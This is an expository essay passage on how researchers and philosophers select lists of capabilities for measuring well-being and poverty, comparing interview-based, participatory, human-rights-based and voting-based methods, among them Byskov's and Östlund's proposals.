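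## What happens when people are asked which capabilities matter?

The UN's expert group chose seven domains of well-being before it sent its questionnaire to the public. Other researchers have given the people they study a larger part in the choice. Some began with a philosopher's list, some with human rights law, and others with what people in poverty told them about their lives.

### Testing Nussbaum's list in interviews

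In *Disadvantage* (2007), the political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit set out to help governments in rich countries find and support the people who are worst off. They started from Nussbaum's ten capabilities, but they thought that academics' own lives give them little insight into disadvantage, so they decided to check the list with people who knew more about it.

Between July 2004 and January 2005, they and their assistants interviewed 38 people, about two thirds of them in Israel and the rest in England. They looked for people who either worked in welfare services or depended on them, rather than a random sample. The first group included social workers and doctors. The second, which included refugees and people who had been homeless, was harder to reach and slightly smaller.

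A later round in Israel added about 60 people, and Wolff and de-Shalit report that the results were much the same. But about 40 of the 60 were social work students who wrote down their answers after a 90-minute discussion of the research. Their agreement only weakly confirms the earlier results, because they had just heard how the researchers thought about the subject.

Interviewers began by asking, without prompts, what matters most in a human life. People commonly mentioned health, a home, paid work, education and a sense of belonging. Many also wanted to feel valued or useful. A surprising number left out food, probably because they took it for granted.

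The interviewers then gave people a card listing 14 items and asked them to comment on each. Ten were Nussbaum's, in shorter wording. Wolff and de-Shalit had added three: doing good to others, living within the law, and understanding the law. The remaining item, complete independence from other people's help, was a dummy. Anyone who approved of it as readily as the others was probably not thinking about their answers. Most people rejected or qualified it, which gave the researchers some confidence in the other answers.

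They had added "doing good to others" because they thought Nussbaum's list treats people too much as recipients. Some severely disabled people, for example, are upset that they cannot make a visitor a cup of tea. Most interviewees supported this item warmly. One said, "Being human means not only to receive; one wants to give."

Living within the law was more controversial. The researchers had in mind a low-paid parent who evades tax or buys stolen goods to keep the children decently clothed, and who cannot complain about it without risking arrest. A former prisoner recalled how excited he was when he first paid his fares on the bus and the Underground. But two lawyers rejected the item, pointing out that many people who break the law lead good lives. They seem to have misunderstood the item, which was about whether people can live decently without breaking the law.

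The interviews produced one new item, the ability to communicate, including in the local language. A volunteer at a British centre for asylum seekers kept returning to the subject. A lawyer in Israel said that clients who were not "verbally independent" could hardly achieve any of their goals. The problem also affects native speakers who cannot explain their situation to an official.

Finally, the interviewers asked for the three most important items. People had named four, five or more when there was no limit. From the answers, Wolff and de-Shalit identified six priorities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; affiliation; control over one's environment; and senses, imagination and thought.

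### Prompts from philosophy and from law

*Valuing Freedoms* (Alkire 2002) used a philosopher's list more loosely, as a set of prompts. It studied three projects in Pakistan that aimed to raise women's incomes through goat-rearing, adult literacy and rose-growing, and compared an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of each with an assessment of how the participants' capabilities had changed. The two methods can give different results. A literacy class that adds nothing to a woman's earnings looks worthless if only money is counted, but she may be very glad that she can read.

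According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alkire's method has two stages. In the first, philosophers look for people's basic reasons for acting by repeatedly asking why they do what they do. A woman might say that she grows roses to earn money, wants the money for a bus fare, and wants the fare to visit her sister. If she has no further reason for wanting to see her sister, her basic reason is sociability.

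Alkire adapted this procedure from the philosopher John Finnis and arrived at seven dimensions: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. In the second stage, a facilitator helps a local group discuss what its members need and what they want to do about it. The facilitator uses the seven dimensions to make sure nobody overlooks a major part of life.

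In Pakistan, Alkire found that even very poor people valued religion and social participation as well as material things, which an outside planner might well have missed. But she had prompted them about both religion and social participation, so the finding does not show that people would have raised them unasked. None of her seven prompts mentions physical safety or a say in politics. In district A, where both are scarce, a facilitator who relied on these prompts might hear less about either than one who used Nussbaum's list.

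In Britain, an official inquiry called the Equalities Review commissioned Tania Burchardt and Polly Vizard of the London School of Economics to develop a framework for monitoring equality. In *Definition of equality and framework for measurement*, they defined equality in terms of capabilities, so they needed to say which ones. They drew their first draft of the list from law.

*Developing a capability list* describes how researchers first derived a core list from international human rights agreements. The review then hired the polling company Ipsos MORI to hold discussions with the general public and with people at risk of discrimination and disadvantage, who helped refine and expand the core list. The resulting list had ten domains, including life, health, education, physical security and a say in decisions.

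Working in this order protects unpopular minorities. If the people at the discussions had cared little about prisoners, for example, the core would still have protected prisoners, because the participants' task was to add to it, not replace it. The participants also had less to decide, since governments had settled much of the list when they negotiated the treaties.

### Starting from experiences of poverty

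In *The Individual Deprivation Measure*, Wisor, Bessell and colleagues, a team led by the Australian National University, wanted a measure of poverty that would reveal differences between women and men. According to CROP, an international research programme on poverty, the work had three phases. Researchers first visited 18 communities in six countries to learn how people who had experienced poverty thought it should be measured. They then developed and tested possible dimensions, and finally tried out the finished measure in the Philippines.

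According to the University of Birmingham, the measure covers 15 areas of life. Some, such as food, water, shelter, education and energy, also appear in other poverty surveys. Others are much less common, including freedom from violence, family planning, supportive relationships, leisure time, decent work and a voice in the community. The measure also records how deprived a person is in each area, whereas many surveys record only whether she falls below a line. Because it assesses individuals, it can show deprivation within a household that the global Multidimensional Poverty Index misses.

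ATD Fourth World, an international movement that includes many people living in poverty, went further and made such people co-researchers. It worked with the University of Oxford for three years in Bangladesh, Bolivia, France, Tanzania, the United Kingdom and the United States. The University of Oxford's *Exposing the hidden dimensions of poverty* says the researchers wondered what the usual measures of income, health, education and living standards were missing.

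*Unveiling the hidden dimensions of poverty* (Godinot, 2019) describes the method, which ATD Fourth World calls the Merging of Knowledge. Academics, practitioners and people with direct experience of poverty each contributed what they knew, and the other groups challenged it in a long series of discussions. The researchers also listened to hundreds of other people in poverty. Each country produced its own set of dimensions, and the teams then identified nine that all six shared.

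ATD Fourth World's *The hidden dimensions of poverty* (2019) arranges the nine in three groups:

- The core experience of poverty is disempowerment, suffering in body, mind and heart, and struggle and resistance.
- The relational dimensions are social maltreatment, institutional maltreatment and unrecognised contribution.
- The privations are lack of decent work, insufficient and insecure income, and material and social deprivation.

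Five further factors, such as where people live and how long their poverty lasts, affect how they experience all nine.

Most of these dimensions are not capabilities. Income is a means, and struggle describes what people do in response to poverty. The participants were explaining what poverty is like, so anyone who wants a capability list has to translate their answers. Disempowerment translates easily into a lack of control over one's life, but it is harder to say which capability corresponds to struggle and resistance.

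### What recurs, and what experts left out

In 2005, Alkire asked what patterns there are in the capabilities that poor people around the world regard as central. Three of these projects give a rough answer.

| Theme | Interviews in Israel and England: six priorities | Individual Deprivation Measure | Hidden dimensions of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material needs | Food and shelter, under bodily health | Food, water, shelter, clothing, energy | Material and social deprivation; insecure income |
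| Health | Bodily health | Health care, family planning | Suffering in body, mind and heart |
| Work | Under control over one's environment | Decent work | Lack of decent work |
| Relations with others | Affiliation | Supportive relationships | Social maltreatment |
| Power over one's life | Control over one's environment | Voice | Disempowerment |
| Safety from violence | Bodily integrity | Freedom from violence | No separate dimension |
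| Education | Senses, imagination and thought | Education | No separate dimension |

The first five themes appear in every column, even though people in very different countries arrived at them by different methods. This supports Sen's prediction that some basic capabilities would be on every relevant list. It is also some evidence in Nussbaum's favor that people with different outlooks can agree on part of her list.

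However, the agreement is looser than it looks in the table. Suffering in body, mind and heart includes much besides illness, and a person whose neighbours insult her may still have good friends. The nine hidden dimensions also had to be common to all six countries, so the list left out anything that mattered a great deal in Bangladesh but not in France, and adding a country could only shorten it.

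Participants in several projects cared about how others treat them and whether anyone values what they do. The interviewees in Israel and England wanted to feel useful, and the teams in the six-country study named unrecognised contribution. The Multidimensional Poverty Index has no indicator for either. It also leaves out violence, leisure, decent work and having a voice, all of which the Individual Deprivation Measure includes.

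Philosophers had overlooked less of this than statisticians had. Nussbaum's list already included respect, play, political participation and safety from assault, and Wolff and de-Shalit had thought of doing good to others as a capability before they began their formal interviews. Institutional maltreatment is a better example of what philosophers missed. Nussbaum's list covers discrimination and humiliation but has no separate item for how offices, courts and schools treat poor people.

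### Do different people choose differently?

Some of the differences between interviewees' answers reflected their circumstances. Most interviewees under 30 did not mention living a life of normal length, while older people did. A disabled interviewee dismissed both bodily health and bodily integrity, saying it was ridiculous to think that a good life requires a perfect body. The interviewee may have misunderstood the two items, since neither demands perfection, but the reaction shows that some readers can feel insulted by a description that others find harmless.

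People also disagreed about private property. Nussbaum added it to her list after poor women in India convinced her that owning property could transform their lives. Several interviewees in Britain doubted that it belonged on the list, as did some who had lived on an Israeli kibbutz, where members hold property in common. Owning property may matter most to people whose relatives could otherwise turn them out of the house.

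These examples do not show how far rich and poor people disagree in general. Wolff and de-Shalit claim no statistical significance for their results, and they sought out people who lived with disadvantage or worked with it. Their poor and better-off interviewees did share some concerns, and both groups described complete dependence on others as a serious disadvantage. David Clark's finding about people who live in shacks suggests that rich and poor people may agree that housing matters but set very different thresholds for it.

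*Gender really matters*, from the International Women's Development Agency (IWDA), presents testimony from women and men in the six countries where researchers developed the Individual Deprivation Measure. IWDA was a partner in the project. The accounts showed how expectations about women's and men's roles shape the poverty each of them lives with. Neither women nor men described poverty as a line that people cross or simply as a shortage of money.

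Testimony of this kind can show why an item matters, but not how many women or men would choose it. It also suggests that people who choose the same label may disagree about what it means. In the village of 60 men and 40 women, everyone might vote for "leisure time". The men might mean a day off from paid work, and the women an evening when nobody expects them to cook. If the village counted only hours of paid work, it would learn little about the women's leisure.

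### How much does the starting list matter?

All six priorities that emerged from the interviews in Israel and England came from Nussbaum's list. Understanding the law and being able to communicate also came up several times, but Wolff and de-Shalit thought their study was too small to support any conclusion about these two. The six priorities may match Nussbaum's list because she chose well, or because the interviewees named them after reading a card on which ten of the 14 items were hers.

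In their earlier, unprompted answers, people had spoken of health, homes, jobs, education and belonging. Health and belonging stayed almost unchanged in the later answers, as bodily health and affiliation. Life and bodily integrity were added to the priorities, while homes and jobs were no longer named separately but included in "control over one's environment". The earlier answers would lead a minister to think of building houses, but the later ones might not.

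Part of this change came from the researchers' interpretation. When people named something that was not on the card, the interviewers asked what they meant and steered them towards the language of functionings. Wolff and de-Shalit decided that most people who said "housing" meant a home and not just shelter, so they counted it mainly as control over one's environment, whereas Nussbaum puts adequate shelter under bodily health.

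How a researcher classifies answers can change which capability ranks first. Suppose 12 people name bodily health, 10 name control over their environment and 9 name housing, and nobody names more than one of the three. Health leads by 21 to 10 if the researcher counts housing as bodily health, but control leads by 19 to 12 if she counts it as control.

The wording on the card mattered as well. Nussbaum describes practical reason as forming a view of what is good and reflecting critically on how to plan one's life, but the card included only the critical reflection. Some interviewees were puzzled that anyone could think it so important when few people seem to achieve it, and one suggested that the real issue was self-determination. They might have responded more favorably to Nussbaum's full description.

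People also found it hard to think about opportunities instead of achievements. Some said that political involvement could not be essential because many people have no interest in politics. Wolff and de-Shalit point out that the relevant comparison is with people who are not allowed to take part. An interviewer who does not explain this may record a judgment about voting instead of the intended one about the right to vote.

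The dummy item can catch people who agree with everything, but it does not remove these doubts, because a thoughtful person could reject complete independence and still choose play only because she saw it on the card. To test for this, researchers could show two randomly assigned groups different cards, one that includes play and one that includes religion instead. If 30 per cent of the first group chose play and only 5 per cent of the second group suggested it, most of the support for play would depend on the card.

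Researchers still have reason to use prompts as well as open questions. People who speak without prompts tend to concentrate on what they lack or what has happened to them lately, and a prompt reminds them of other things. The interviewees who forgot to mention food would presumably have objected if the researchers had left it off the list. But someone has to choose the prompts. Researchers can at least ask the open question first, as Wolff and de-Shalit did, and publish both sets of answers so that readers can see what changed.

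### Who had the last word?

Taking part meant something different in each project.

| Project | What participants could do | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Three projects in Pakistan | Discuss and rank the effects on their lives | Oxfam, which controlled the funding |
| Interviews in Israel and England | Comment, suggest additions, name priorities | The two philosophers |
| British equality framework | Refine the core list and add to it | Public bodies, advised by researchers |
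| Individual Deprivation Measure | Explain what poverty is and how to measure it | The research team |
| Hidden dimensions of poverty | Work as co-researchers | People in poverty together with academics and practitioners |

Wolff and de-Shalit describe their method as a public version of Rawls's reflective equilibrium, because they considered their interviewees' judgments and theories as well as their own. They say this gives both philosophers and the public some authority. In practice, Wolff and de-Shalit decided what to do with each comment. Their list still included a relationship with other species, which most interviewees thought unimportant, and living within the law, which the lawyers had objected to.

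The researchers had reasons for these decisions, and they openly say that the public's claims need scrutiny. But an interviewee who disagreed with the final list could not change it. She had also spoken only to a researcher, so she had no chance to persuade other interviewees or learn from them. Sen's claim that public discussion helps people form their values gives little support to private interviews.

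Another difficulty is that Wolff and de-Shalit had to decide who was disadvantaged before they could ask disadvantaged people what disadvantage is. They ran pilot interviews and chose people whom almost anyone would call disadvantaged, such as the homeless and the long-term unemployed. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found no sign that the method was circular, but would have liked them to state exactly how they selected people. Choosing only obvious cases might also exclude people whose disadvantage is harder to see, such as a woman with a job and a comfortable house who is afraid of her husband.

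The British participants could discuss the list with one another, but they did not control what happened to it. *18 substantive freedoms for adults and children* gives the public consultation as one of three sources for the list, alongside Sen's theory and human rights. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which has a legal duty to monitor equality, took up the framework. Its *Measurement framework for equality and human rights* (2017) later replaced its earlier ones. The power to revise the criteria therefore lay with a public body that reports to Parliament.

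Of the five projects, the hidden dimensions study came closest to community ownership, because people in poverty helped to analyse the evidence as well as supply it. But they were one of three groups, along with academics and practitioners, so if the three had equal influence, people in poverty had a third of it. Governments also remained free to ignore the results.

The study did give some of them a say in a later stage, writing survey questions, which researchers usually do without them. ATD Fourth World's *The Hidden Dimensions of Poverty*, a report on a webinar about the project, describes how people in poverty helped France's national statistics institute write a questionnaire on institutional maltreatment in late 2020. Someone who has waited all day in a benefits office may know which questions would reveal maltreatment and which would miss it.

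Recent capability research does not always involve this kind of participation. *A Capability-Based Index of Women's Well-Being in Assam, India* (2026) uses a large survey to assess individual women on health and hygiene, economic security, social relations, and psychological and emotional well-being. Such a survey can reveal much about women's lives that is missing from household figures, but women can answer questions about their health or income without having any say in whether those are the right things to ask about.

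### What agreement leaves open

Even if every project had given people full control and they had all chosen the same items, their agreement would not prove that the items are valuable, because people can share a prejudice or an adaptive preference. An item can also be valuable when few people support it. Most of the interviewees in Israel and England thought relationships with other species mattered little, but one who had been homeless said that caring for a dog teaches homeless people to take responsibility and is a first step towards changing their situation.

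A researcher who counts opinions will give that remark very little weight. Nussbaum judges by the quality of the arguments, so she could treat it as the most useful comment about the item. Proceduralists also have a reason to take it seriously, since other people might have changed their minds if they had heard it.

Agreeing on a list of capabilities also doesn't settle how much weight each one should get. Asking people for their three priorities does not show how much health they would give up for a greater sense of belonging. Wolff and de-Shalit hoped to avoid this question by looking for people who do badly in several ways at once. To illustrate, the following invented scores compare three groups with the rest of the population. Higher scores are better.

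| Group | Health | Belonging | Control over one's environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless adults | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| Old people living alone | 40 | 35 | 70 |
| Recent immigrants | 75 | 50 | 30 |

Homeless adults come last on all three, so they are worst off whatever the weights. A government could start helping them without first deciding whether health matters more than belonging. The order of the other two groups depends on the weights. With equal weights, old people living alone do slightly worse, averaging about 48 against the immigrants' 52. If control counts for half, and health and belonging for a quarter each, the immigrants do worse, with about 46 against 54.

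When no group comes last on everything, Wolff and de-Shalit propose that a government consult the public, collect many different sets of weights, and rank all the groups by each set. If the same groups are near the bottom almost every time, the government can be fairly confident that those groups need help first. As a shortcut, it could look only at the capabilities that most people consider important and find out who does badly on several of them. Wolff and de-Shalit admit that this would overlook someone who does very badly on several of the less popular ones.

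Someone would still have to decide whose weights to include. If a health ministry collected 20 sets of weights and 15 came from hospital managers, the groups in poor health would probably rank among the worst off. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews worries that measuring disadvantage on many dimensions is less transparent than using a single measure of costs and benefits, and so gives special interests more room to influence the result.

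The method cannot help the ministry much with districts A and B, because their ranking changes with the weights. Wolff and de-Shalit suggest that a society in which rankings keep changing like this may be reasonably equal, although they accept that there may still be work to do. But 60 per cent of adults in A cannot move about safely. If the ministry can pay only for street lights in A or for schools in B, it has to decide which matters more, even if every resident of both districts agrees that safety and schooling belong on the list.

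## Can philosophical and democratic selection be combined?

Wolff and de-Shalit kept a relationship with other species on their list although most of their interviewees thought it unimportant. If the interviewees had decided, they might have dropped an item that a philosopher had good reasons to include. The philosopher Morten Byskov has looked for a way to combine philosophical argument with public choice so that neither automatically overrides the other.

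### Kinds of selection method

In his 2017 article, Byskov mentioned ten ways of selecting capabilities, among them statistical analysis, human rights theory and the use of people's stories. He thought every one was open to the same objections as philosophers' lists or democratic ones. In a 2018 book, *The Capability Approach in Practice*, he sorted the proposed methods into types.

Foundational methods start from a basic value or principle, as Nussbaum starts from dignity. Procedural methods, such as Sen's, leave the selection to the people concerned. Byskov also recognises ad hoc methods, in which researchers choose capabilities for practical reasons such as the available data. He argues that choosing capabilities for development requires a mixed method that combines philosophical argument with public choice.

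A mixed method can be comparative or synthesising. In a comparative method, one list is the standard and overrides any capability that conflicts with it. The British equality framework seems to be comparative, with human rights law as the standard. In a synthesising method, the philosophical list and the public's list have equal standing.

Byskov prefers synthesis because he thinks each side can make up for the other's weaknesses. A philosopher may notice that landowners have dominated a discussion, or that some people have stopped asking for what they lack. The public can correct a philosopher whose experience is narrow and give the result an authority she lacks. Byskov also interprets local people's claim to set development goals as a claim to both expertise and political authority, so he expects them to contribute knowledge as well as consent.

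### Three stages

Byskov's synthesising method has three stages:

1. Working from practice to theory, a philosopher draws up a list that she can defend by argument.
2. The public discusses her list, adapts it to local conditions or rejects it, and settles on a list of its own.
3. Philosophers and the public compare the two lists and criticise both, hoping to agree on one.

They then repeat the process, because even an agreed list stays open to revision.

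In the village of 60 men and 40 women, the original vote chose income, roads and a voice in the council. Suppose a philosopher had proposed income, clean water and safety at home. Both the vote and her reasoning would then support income. She could point out that all 40 women named safety, and the men could tell her that the road is the only way to reach a clinic, which she did not know. They might then agree on income, roads and safety.

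The villagers see the philosopher's list before they write their own, much as Wolff and de-Shalit's interviewees saw a card before they named their priorities. If the two lists match, the villagers may simply have followed hers. They could avoid this by writing a first list before she shows them anything.

A more serious problem is that Byskov's method has no rule for settling the disagreement if the men still want a voice on the council instead of safety after everyone has talked. He accepts this because he thinks disagreement is part of politics, small compromises are worth having, and people who disagree now may agree in a later round.

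That is reasonable when waiting does little harm, but a woman whose husband beats her cannot wait for several rounds of talks. The village also keeps using its existing criteria during the talks, so people who like those criteria gain from a stalemate.

### Östlund's vote

In 2021 the philosopher Sebastian Östlund proposed a remedy for urgent situations such as pandemics, floods and wildfires, in which a government may face two demands and be unable to meet both. In a pandemic, one side may want people to control their own tests and treatment, while the other puts health first even if officials have to override some people's wishes. After a flood, one side may want excellent shelter for some families and the other basic shelter for everyone.

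Östlund wants a method that gives philosophy and democracy equal influence and also produces a decision. Letting each side choose the same number of items would be unfair, because one side might decide what shelter people get while the other decides only what hobbies they can take up.

Instead, he proposes that officials combine the two lists and set aside the pairs of capabilities that conflict. One representative of the philosophers and one of the public (the "democrats") then receive the same number of votes, say 100. Each representative divides all of their votes among the pairs according to how much each pair matters. The side with more votes on a pair wins it. If the two sides tie on every pair, they vote again.

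| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 26 | 30 | 25 | 19 |
| Democrats | 31 | 23 | 22 | 24 |
| Winner | Democrats | Philosophers | Philosophers | Democrats |

In Östlund's example, each side wins two pairs. The philosophers' pairs are worth 30 + 25 = 55 of their own votes, and the democrats' are worth 31 + 24 = 55 of theirs. Östlund thinks both sides do better than in a stalemate, where neither gains anything from the disputed pairs.

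This is true only if losing a pair is no worse than leaving it unsettled. A resident who regards compulsory treatment as an assault would rather have no policy than the one she voted against. The votes show how much each side wants to win a pair, but not how much losing would harm it.

### Voting strategically

The calculation also assumes that both sides vote honestly. If the democrats foresaw the philosophers' votes, they could do better by misreporting their own priorities.

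| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 26 | 30 | 25 | 19 |
| Democrats, voting strategically | 27 | 31 | 26 | 16 |
| Winner | Democrats | Democrats | Democrats | Philosophers |

The democrats now win three pairs, worth 31 + 23 + 22 = 76 by their honest votes instead of 55, while the philosophers keep only one pair, worth 19 to them. But if the philosophers foresaw this, they could cast 28, 32, 27 and 13 and win three pairs themselves.

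If each side has 100 votes to divide among four pairs, a side that knows its opponent's votes can always win at least three pairs. The opponent must have put at least 25 votes on one pair, which leaves at most 75 on the other three. Beating each of those three by one vote takes at most 78 votes.

Secret ballots would make this harder, but they would not help after a tie on every pair, because each side would know that the other's votes were identical to its own. In Östlund's example, the first round ends in such a tie, with both sides casting 26, 25, 25 and 24. If the democrats expected the philosophers to repeat those votes, they could cast 27, 26, 26 and 21 and win three pairs. The side that guessed better would then have more influence, although the method is supposed to give both sides equal influence.

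### What Östlund leaves unsettled

Östlund points out that his method needs more than one conflict. With a single pair, both sides would put all 100 votes on it and always tie. Even with several pairs, each side might win only one while the rest stayed tied. He considers making the sides vote until they settle every pair, but this would take time, and their later votes might no longer reflect what they think.

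He also assumes that philosophers agree among themselves, as do members of the public. This avoids problems such as the voting cycle in district A, where each option lost to another. If residents are divided this way, it is unclear how their representative should vote. Philosophers are also divided, since Nussbaum has a strong reason to defend play and Claassen has a weaker one.

Östlund suggests that the method could also be used to judge decisions reached in other ways. After a flood, for example, residents who had lost every dispute with the experts could argue that a fairer procedure would have given them something, and ask for compensation. This use is less vulnerable to strategic behaviour if someone can establish afterwards what each side really wanted.

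### Why should philosophers get half the votes?

Suppose 100 votes go to a panel of ten philosophers and another 100 to the 10,000 adults of a district. Each philosopher then has ten votes and each resident has a hundredth of a vote, so a philosopher has a thousand times as much influence as a resident. A philosopher who also lives in the district counts in both groups.

This conflicts with Crocker's view that a democratic decision should treat all adults as equals. Östlund could reply that he wants equality between two kinds of consideration, not between two groups of people, so philosophical arguments would get half the influence however many philosophers there were. But someone would still have to choose who casts the votes that represent those arguments.

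Equal weight also suits arguments poorly, because an argument should count according to whether it is sound. If a philosopher has shown that women need safety at home, her conclusion should not lose because she gave it too few votes, and if her argument is bad, it should get none. Östlund's method may even force her to give up safety to win clean water. A constitutional right would protect women better, because nobody would have to use votes to secure it.

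Most residents cannot estimate how fast an infection will spread during a pandemic, so they have reason to trust the estimates of disease experts. This may give the experts a stronger claim to influence, but it doesn't show that they should have half the say over how much freedom people should give up to slow the infection.

The philosopher Richard Wollheim described a puzzle that helps explain what goes wrong. A citizen thinks one policy is best, but every other citizen prefers another. Because she also believes in democracy, she seems to conclude that the government should adopt both, although it can adopt only one.

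Östlund thinks the puzzle shows why people need a way to break ties. But one of the citizen's judgments is about which policy is better, and the other is about which policy the government should adopt when people disagree. She can go on thinking that her neighbours are wrong and still accept that their decision stands. If so, there is no need to give the two judgments equal weight and add them up.

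### Letting theorists propose and the public decide

This distinction leads to a simpler arrangement in which theorists propose criteria and criticise the public's choices, but the public decides. The philosopher-citizen in *Making Capability Lists* plays the theorist's role. In Byskov's terms, the arrangement is closer to a comparative method than to a synthesis, because the public's list prevails when theorists disagree with it.

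A text published by the Nuffield Foundation calls philosophy of this kind "democratic underlabour". The phrase comes from John Locke, who described himself as an under-labourer clearing the ground for knowledge. Here the philosopher helps citizens deliberate better and make better decisions together.

Byskov cites Andrea Sangiovanni's distinction between the descriptive, interpretative and critical tasks of philosophy. A philosopher could do all three in the village without a vote. She could describe how each voting rule affects the women's choices, ask what the men mean by "a voice in the council", and argue that they are wrong to leave out safety.

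The arrangement can also work in an emergency. Residents could authorise their council to act at once after a flood, provided it explains its choices to them within a month. They could then change the criteria, although by then some families might have spent weeks in bad shelters.

Its main weakness is that the public can ignore good criticism. The men may listen and still leave safety off the list. A short list of the capabilities people need to take part would give the women some protection, but it would not cover everything a philosopher might have good reason to defend.

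### Justifying standards to each person

The public may also choose criteria that some of its members have no reason to accept. In *Public Justification, Evaluative Standards, and Different Perspectives in the Attribution of Disability*, Baccarini and Lekić Barunčić (2023) try to prevent this when people decide which conditions count as mental disabilities. For example, psychiatrists used to treat homosexuality as a disorder, and many voters might have agreed with them. Wrongly refusing to recognize someone as disabled also does harm, because she may lose support she needs.

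Baccarini and Lekić Barunčić adapt a theory by the American political philosopher Gerald Gaus. They start from what matters to a particular person, including her beliefs, preferences and emotions, and ask whether sound reasoning from there supports a proposed standard. They then ask the same question for everyone else. A standard is publicly justified only if each person has reason to accept it, but the reasons can differ. For example, the two residents of district A who wanted street lights for different purposes would both have reason to accept safe movement as a capability that counts.

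Nussbaum also seeks agreement among people with different outlooks, but she builds her list on an idea of dignity that she hopes they share. *Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities* (2025) finds her theory ambiguous because she treats the ten capabilities as substantive moral principles but also justifies them by an overlapping consensus. When a reasonable citizen rejects an item, it should stay on the list if it is a sound moral principle, but it may have to be removed if its justification depends on consensus.

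Nussbaum's capability for affiliation, for example, includes being able to imagine another person's situation. An autistic woman may find this difficult and deny that her life is worse for it. Under the method inspired by Gaus, nobody could call her disabled on this basis unless sound reasoning from her own concerns showed that she was missing something.

Even when a standard passes this test, Baccarini and Lekić Barunčić ask whether the difficulty comes from the person or from her surroundings. Suppose noise and bright lights keep her from working in an ordinary office. If employers could justifiably be expected to provide quieter workplaces, the problem lies with the workplaces, and she does not have a disability in this respect.

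They also distinguish between a standard's justification, validation and legitimacy. Good reasons justify a standard, an accepted procedure such as a vote or a court ruling validates it, and its legitimacy is its moral authority. In 2013, Croatian voters approved a ban on same-sex marriage. Baccarini and Lekić Barunčić think one could accept the referendum as a way of making the decision and still tell same-sex couples that the ban lacks full legitimacy, because it cannot be justified to them.

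Here they disagree with Claassen, who, as they read him, makes legitimacy depend on the democratic decision. They also object that his philosopher may recommend whatever she thinks the best reasons support, even if some citizens cannot accept those reasons.

### Who decides what someone has reason to accept?

Baccarini and Lekić Barunčić would assign the selection to groups that include psychiatrists, patients, activists and specialists in ethics. On questions of value, the experts would have no more say than anyone else. The group may conclude that a person has reason to accept a standard even though she denies having one, which allows it to set aside an adaptive preference. It needs very strong evidence to overrule her.

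Gaus argued that such a demand respects a person's freedom, because it asks her to live "as you would see fit if you adequately employed your reason". Baccarini and Lekić Barunčić admit that people could abuse this power, as psychiatrists have abused theirs, but think the risk is worth taking. Starting from the woman's own concerns restricts the group more than a list based on dignity, but its members still decide what follows from those concerns, so she needs a way to challenge their conclusion.

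The method may also give one person too much power to block a standard. The man in district A, for example, believes that scripture settles the place of women. If no sound reasoning from his beliefs supports counting women's say in the council, that criterion is not justified to him, and so it is not publicly justified. Östlund raises a similar objection to selecting only the capabilities on which both sides agree. Whoever wants to include the fewest capabilities gets their way, so a party with an empty list would exclude them all.

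Baccarini and Lekić Barunčić sometimes restrict the requirement to reasonable people, which might exclude the man's objection. But then somebody must decide what counts as reasonable, which would reopen many of the disputes about philosophers' lists.

How much this matters depends on what the standard is used for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the purpose of a capability theory affects how people should select capabilities as well as which ones they select. A psychiatrist who has no justified standard for calling someone disabled should usually hesitate to do so, and one person's objection may be enough reason to stop. But if one objection were also enough when a ministry compares districts A and B, one man could keep the exclusion of women from the council out of the figures.
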